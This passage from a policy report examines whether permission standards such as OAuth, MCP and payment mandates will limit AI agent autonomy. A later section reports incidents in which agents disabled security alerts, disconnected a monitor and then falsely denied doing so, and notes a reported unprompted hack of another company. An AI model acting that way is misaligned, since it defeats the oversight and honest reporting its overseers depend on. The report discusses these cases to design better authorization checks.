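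The advertisers didn't need to capture the Do Not Track standard, because nobody could make them obey it. Californian law later made a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, legally enforceable. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring that signal, among other things. A permission standard for agents has the same weakness as Do Not Track wherever it depends on a service that would lose money by complying.

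In 2012, engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which lets browsers play copy-protected video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that American law can punish people who get around copy protection, even for legitimate purposes such as security research. It asked W3C members to promise not to use that law against people whose conduct was otherwise lawful, but the members never agreed.

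Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, approved EME in July 2017. The EFF appealed, which forced a vote of the members. In September they upheld his decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions, and the EFF resigned from the W3C the same day.

The evidence of capture is weak for the standard as a whole. The main browsers already supported EME, so refusing to standardize it would not have kept copy protection off the web, and supporters argued that the alternative was less secure plug-ins. The rejection of the promise is more troubling, because the promise would have left copy protection in place and only stopped supporters of copy protection from suing people such as researchers. The appeal worked as designed, but the voters included the companies with the most to lose from the promise.

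### What protects outsiders

The IETF publishes its drafts, attendance lists and meeting notes, and anyone can read the WIMSE mailing list archive (IETF, 2026). An outsider can learn from it that a chair's own draft was up for adoption and that someone objected. Model Context Protocol's governance rules also require maintainers to record decisions and the discussions behind them on a shared chat server. The FIDO Alliance's drafting is harder to follow because it is open only to members.

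Open participation does not spread influence evenly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of the IETF in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of RFC drafts from 2010 to 2019. They also cite critics who say the IETF's confrontational style keeps nonprofit groups out. Appeals are similarly limited because the person appealing has to know the procedure and follow the work closely enough to notice a mistake in time.

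Companies can also ignore a standard or write another. In the 1980s, the European Community, IBM and national telephone administrations backed a set of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which was meant to replace those of the internet. OSI was so complicated that different companies' versions often failed to work together. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI were coordinating their work by email over the internet's protocols.

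Companies are freest to reject a standard where none dominates. Edwards found that agent identity still had many competing approaches in November, so a company that dislikes AIMS can choose something else. Leaving MCP would be much harder. Its license lets anyone copy the specification, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a competing version could succeed at MCP's present scale, partly because many potential backers already support MCP through the foundation. Users have even less choice, since they normally get whatever protocol their agent's maker has built in.

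An IETF principle applies directly to her position. *The Internet is for End Users*, which Nottingham published in 2020 as RFC 8890, gives the view of the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises on the internet's long-term design. Under that principle, IETF decisions should favor end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. "End users" includes people affected indirectly, so it would include someone whose meeting appears in the traveler's calendar. Nottingham also warns that the IETF will deserve to lose users' trust if it puts vendors first.

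The document recommends that engineers consult affected people on their own terms, for instance at events they already attend, rather than waiting for them to join a mailing list. It describes civil society groups as a primary channel for this, but notes that few can take part broadly. It also says that web browsers protect users by limiting what each website can do on their machines, and because users can switch browsers. An agent could play the same role if its owner can replace it without losing access to the services she uses.

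RFC 8890 is informational, and each working group decides what counts as harm to users. McGuinness's draft would be a good test if the OAuth group took it up, because its shared mission identifier helps auditors but reduces the traveler's privacy. Under Nottingham's principle, the group should design a more private version before publishing the standard.

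## Whether these standards will limit agent autonomy

Permission standards let a service refuse an agent that asks for too much, but they mostly leave the deployer to decide what counts as too much and when the agent has to ask a person. They are most likely to set firm limits in payments and inside companies, where a bank or an employer can refuse an agent that lacks the right credentials. Elsewhere they may increase what agents do alone, because people delegate more when delegation is easy and seems safe.

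### Autonomy, capability and reach

An agent's autonomy is what it may do without a person's approval, and its capability is what it can do at all. The traveler's agent may be able to choose and pay for a flight, yet still have to show her each one first. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy without changing its model, tools or surroundings. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

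| Level | User's role | How the flight booking might go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She searches and books, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes fare rules |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks what she prefers; she can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it gets stuck or needs her to approve the payment |
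| 5 | Observer | The agent buys the ticket, and she can only read its log or shut it off |

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. A program that does calculations in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for everything within an agent's reach, including its tools and permissions. OAuth scopes mostly restrict the action space. A narrower scope reduces what the agent can do alone, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining actions need the traveler's approval.

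*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. For example, a nonrefundable ticket remains nonrefundable even if the traveler approved the purchase.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues in which levels of autonomy correlate with how general an AI system's abilities are. Capability matters, since few people would let an agent buy tickets if it often chose the wrong city. But for setting permissions, it is more useful to separate autonomy from capability, because a bank and a hobbyist may reasonably give the same software different amounts of freedom. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) calls the amount an organization allows the "Allowed Autonomy Level" and bases it on how much accountability the organization will accept for the agent.

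However, the level numbers mean different things in different papers. At level 2 in *Separating Capability from Permission*, an agent only makes suggestions and a person carries them out. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a level 2 agent may take a consequential action once a person has approved it. Feng and colleagues' level 2 agent does its own share of the task. An airline that accepted "level 2 agents" would have to specify which scale it was using.

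### Certificates for autonomy

A certificate could let a service check which of these levels an agent operates at. Feng and colleagues propose that a developer submit an agent to an outside body, with evidence that it operates at a stated level and no higher. The body would test the agent and issue a certificate that other companies' software could read. An airline could then accept only agents certified to get approval before paying, which would limit autonomy much more directly than a scope does.

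The certificate would cover only a particular set of tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it when either changed. That suits a bank's internal agent better than one that connects to new MCP servers as it works.

Certifiers can also be careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

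### Code as regulation

The idea that technical design can govern behavior is older than AI agents. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that four things regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Online, the architecture is largely software, hence his slogan "code is law". He gave the example of AOL, which capped its chat rooms at 23 people. The cap prevented members from addressing a crowd there, so AOL didn't need to forbid it or punish anyone.

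Software can prevent violations that the law usually punishes afterward. If a payment provider's system rejects every charge above $600, the limit holds even if the traveler's agent misinterprets or ignores it. Such limits are attractive for controlling programs whose next step nobody can reliably predict.

Lessig argued that the people who write code choose its rules and can change them, and that governments can press companies to write code that is easier to regulate. On his account, whoever writes the permission standards for agents helps govern them.

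Chan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agent infrastructure, the systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they interact with the world. They compare training a model to follow instructions with driver training, and agent infrastructure with traffic lights and speed cameras. The comparison is apt, but it also shows a weakness, because a driver can run a red light. Similarly, a developer can ignore MCP's advice to confirm sensitive operations. A server that rejects an invalid token is more like AOL's cap.

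### The case that standards will fix limits

A service can enforce only the limits it receives, so whoever decides what a token or mandate can contain also decides which of the traveler's wishes an airline or bank can check. AP2 has a field for a maximum price, so her payment provider can refuse a $640 fare that is above her limit. If no format can express a wish, she has to rely on the agent to follow it.

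Early choices may also last. Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss, introducing an essay by Rodriguez (2026), wrote that the agent economy's defaults are "still soft" but won't stay that way for long. They want delegation, payment scopes and agent identity to become open standards before they become competing product features.

Chan and colleagues cite the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet providers use to tell each other where to send traffic, as an example of how hard a common protocol is to replace. A provider can announce a route without proving that it has one. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally sent out false routing information and took the site down worldwide. A version that checks these announcements exists, but providers have been slow to adopt it. This history supports the claim that standards persist, but not that they will be strict,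 since a format with weak limits could be just as hard to replace.

Dominant services can speed up adoption of a standard by refusing anyone who doesn't use it, as Twitter and Google did with OAuth. They could also give agents a separate interface, with faster access in return for stricter rules. In 2025, Chan and colleagues thought such interfaces might catch on because agents had trouble with web pages made for people, but warned that this trouble might not last. Perplexity's assistant already shops on Amazon's ordinary pages, so a store that wants it to use a separate interface has to offer something better than access.

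Lawmakers may also adopt an existing text, as the EU's AI Act allows for European standards. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the levels of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering association, as a precedent for basing regulation on such a scale. The framework uses Feng and colleagues' levels to help companies sort their own agents by risk. A regulator could use those levels too, but would have to choose among the competing definitions.

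### The case that deployers will decide

The same field in a permission standard can hold a limit of $600 or $60,000. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agent infrastructure is "a platform for policies and norms", not a complete solution. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* includes a level at which an agent acts alone within a "bounded authority envelope". A company could set that boundary to cover a single purchase or a department's whole budget.

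Many of the key rules are also optional. MCP lets developers leave out authorization, and many do. A standard doesn't limit agents much if a server can skip a check and still comply.

An agent that works in the customer's own browser may avoid the standards altogether. It uses a session she has already opened, so the store receives no scope, no spending limit and no record of delegation. If the store has her card on file, the agent may not need a payment mandate either.

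The Ninth Circuit's August ruling makes this route safer for developers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Perplexity had compared its assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than a traditional browser. The judges didn't settle that argument, but Amazon's point is stronger on autonomy because autofill doesn't choose what to buy.

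Identifying an agent doesn't solve the problem either, because a correctly identified agent with a valid token can still buy the wrong ticket. Flanagan suggests that the most compelling reason to identify agents may be to work out who is liable, for example when one exceeds a traveler's budget.

### Easier delegation could widen autonomy

Permission standards could also lead to more autonomy. A traveler who would never give an agent her password might sign a mandate that caps her loss at $600. An agent that had only searched for flights could then buy them.

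Much of the recent work removes interruptions. AP2's open mandates, MCP's extension for businesses and the single consent that Jia and Peng propose all do this, and each moves the user closer to the role of approver or observer in Feng and colleagues' scheme.

Chan and colleagues see easier adoption as a benefit. They expect that linking agents to accountable people would make others more willing to deal with them, much as secure web connections made possible an online retail market worth trillions of dollars. They are more cautious about systems for undoing an agent's actions, because users have less reason to watch their agents, and developers have less reason to build in oversight, if mistakes are easy to reverse.

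An agent's total authority can grow even as each permission gets narrower. Suppose a traveler used to approve every ticket herself and now signs a $600 mandate for each of twenty trips a year. No single purchase can cost her more than $600, but the agent can spend up to $12,000 a year without showing her the flights before it books them.

Because of approval fatigue, fewer approvals don't always mean less protection. One careful decision about a mandate may protect the traveler better than thirty approvals given without attention. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep users attentive and stop an agent whose aims conflict with its user's from exploiting inattention to get riskier actions approved.

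### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent incidents in which its agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while making a repair. It cited an earlier instruction not to send messages, but that instruction applied to a search of old chats. The other agent was migrating a program and disconnected it from a monitor so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not done so.

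Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but they took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said the behavior might be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation yet.

Stricter authorization could have blocked the first change, however the agent interpreted its instructions, if changing the alerts had required a permission that the repair didn't include. The AIMS rule on approvals follows the same principle, that a system the agent doesn't control must make the decision.

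The migration is a harder case. An agent that rewrites a program needs permission to edit it, and broad permission would also let it change the connection to the monitor. OpenAI could run the monitor separately or have another system reject any version that lacks the connection. Neither measure would have stopped the agent from giving the user a false report. To catch that, she would need a change log that the agent couldn't alter.

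### Which failures authorization can stop

Authorization works best when a rule is precise and a system outside the agent can check it, and poorly when the harm depends on what the user meant.

| Failure | Can authorization stop it? |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen token at another service | Yes, if that service checks who the token was meant for |
| The agent buys a ticket above the price limit | Yes, if the limit reaches a company that enforces it |
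| A sub-agent books when it should only search | Yes, if its token allows only searching |
| The agent turns off its monitoring | Yes, if that needs a permission the agent lacks |
| The agent leaks data through tools it may use | Sometimes, by withholding a tool or blocking a risky combination |
| The agent buys an allowed but unsuitable ticket | No, unless a person or another system reviews the choice |
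| The agent lies about what it did | No, but independent records can expose the lie |
| The agent breaks in through a security flaw | Not reliably, because the flaw may let it avoid the check |

The last failure has already occurred. ABC News reports that OpenAI's models previously hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative. Narrow permissions don't fix the flaw, but they can reduce the damage from such an attack by giving the agent fewer systems and credentials to start from.

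Some of the remaining harm is reversible. An airline can refund a ticket and a company can restore a deleted file, if somebody notices in time. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody can undo a physical injury caused by an agent that controls a robot, so in those cases the check has to come before the action.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about the next few years.

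| View | Prediction | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards fix limits | Services turn away agents without suitable credentials, and different companies' agents end up with similar limits | Employers restrict agents on internal systems; Amazon blocks some agents, but under its own terms of use |
| Deployers decide | Agents that follow the same standard differ widely in what they do without asking | MCP and AIMS leave the approval threshold open, and many MCP servers have no login |
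| Easier delegation widens autonomy | After companies adopt mandates or simpler consent, agents make more and larger decisions alone | New formats support absent users, but there is no good before-and-after comparison |

The second view fits the evidence from 2026 best. Amazon's conduct supports only part of the first. It shows that a dominant service will turn agents away, but better credentials wouldn't have met all of Amazon's objections, and a store that wants no outside agents has little reason to specify which credentials they need.

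The first view is most likely to come true in payments, because card networks can make merchants bear the cost of skipping a check. Even then, the traveler would choose the spending limit. A network could require every agent to have a limit while customers raise theirs each year, which would partly fit all three views.

The third view has the least evidence. The consumer survey reported by PYMNTS found that people were more willing to let agents search than to let them pay. Autonomy could therefore grow if mandates made people more confident, but the survey doesn't show that mandates would do so.

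Feng and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much help an agent needs. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it misses a target success rate, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needs determines its autonomy level. However, the test can fail to distinguish autonomy from capability, because an agent built to wait for approval and an agent that isn't good enough will both fail the first round.

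A more direct test of the third view would use real purchases. A payment company could measure the number and value of purchases its customers' agents made without asking in the months before and after it introduced mandates. It would also need to compare these customers with similar ones who had no mandates, because agents may be gaining autonomy anyway as they improve.
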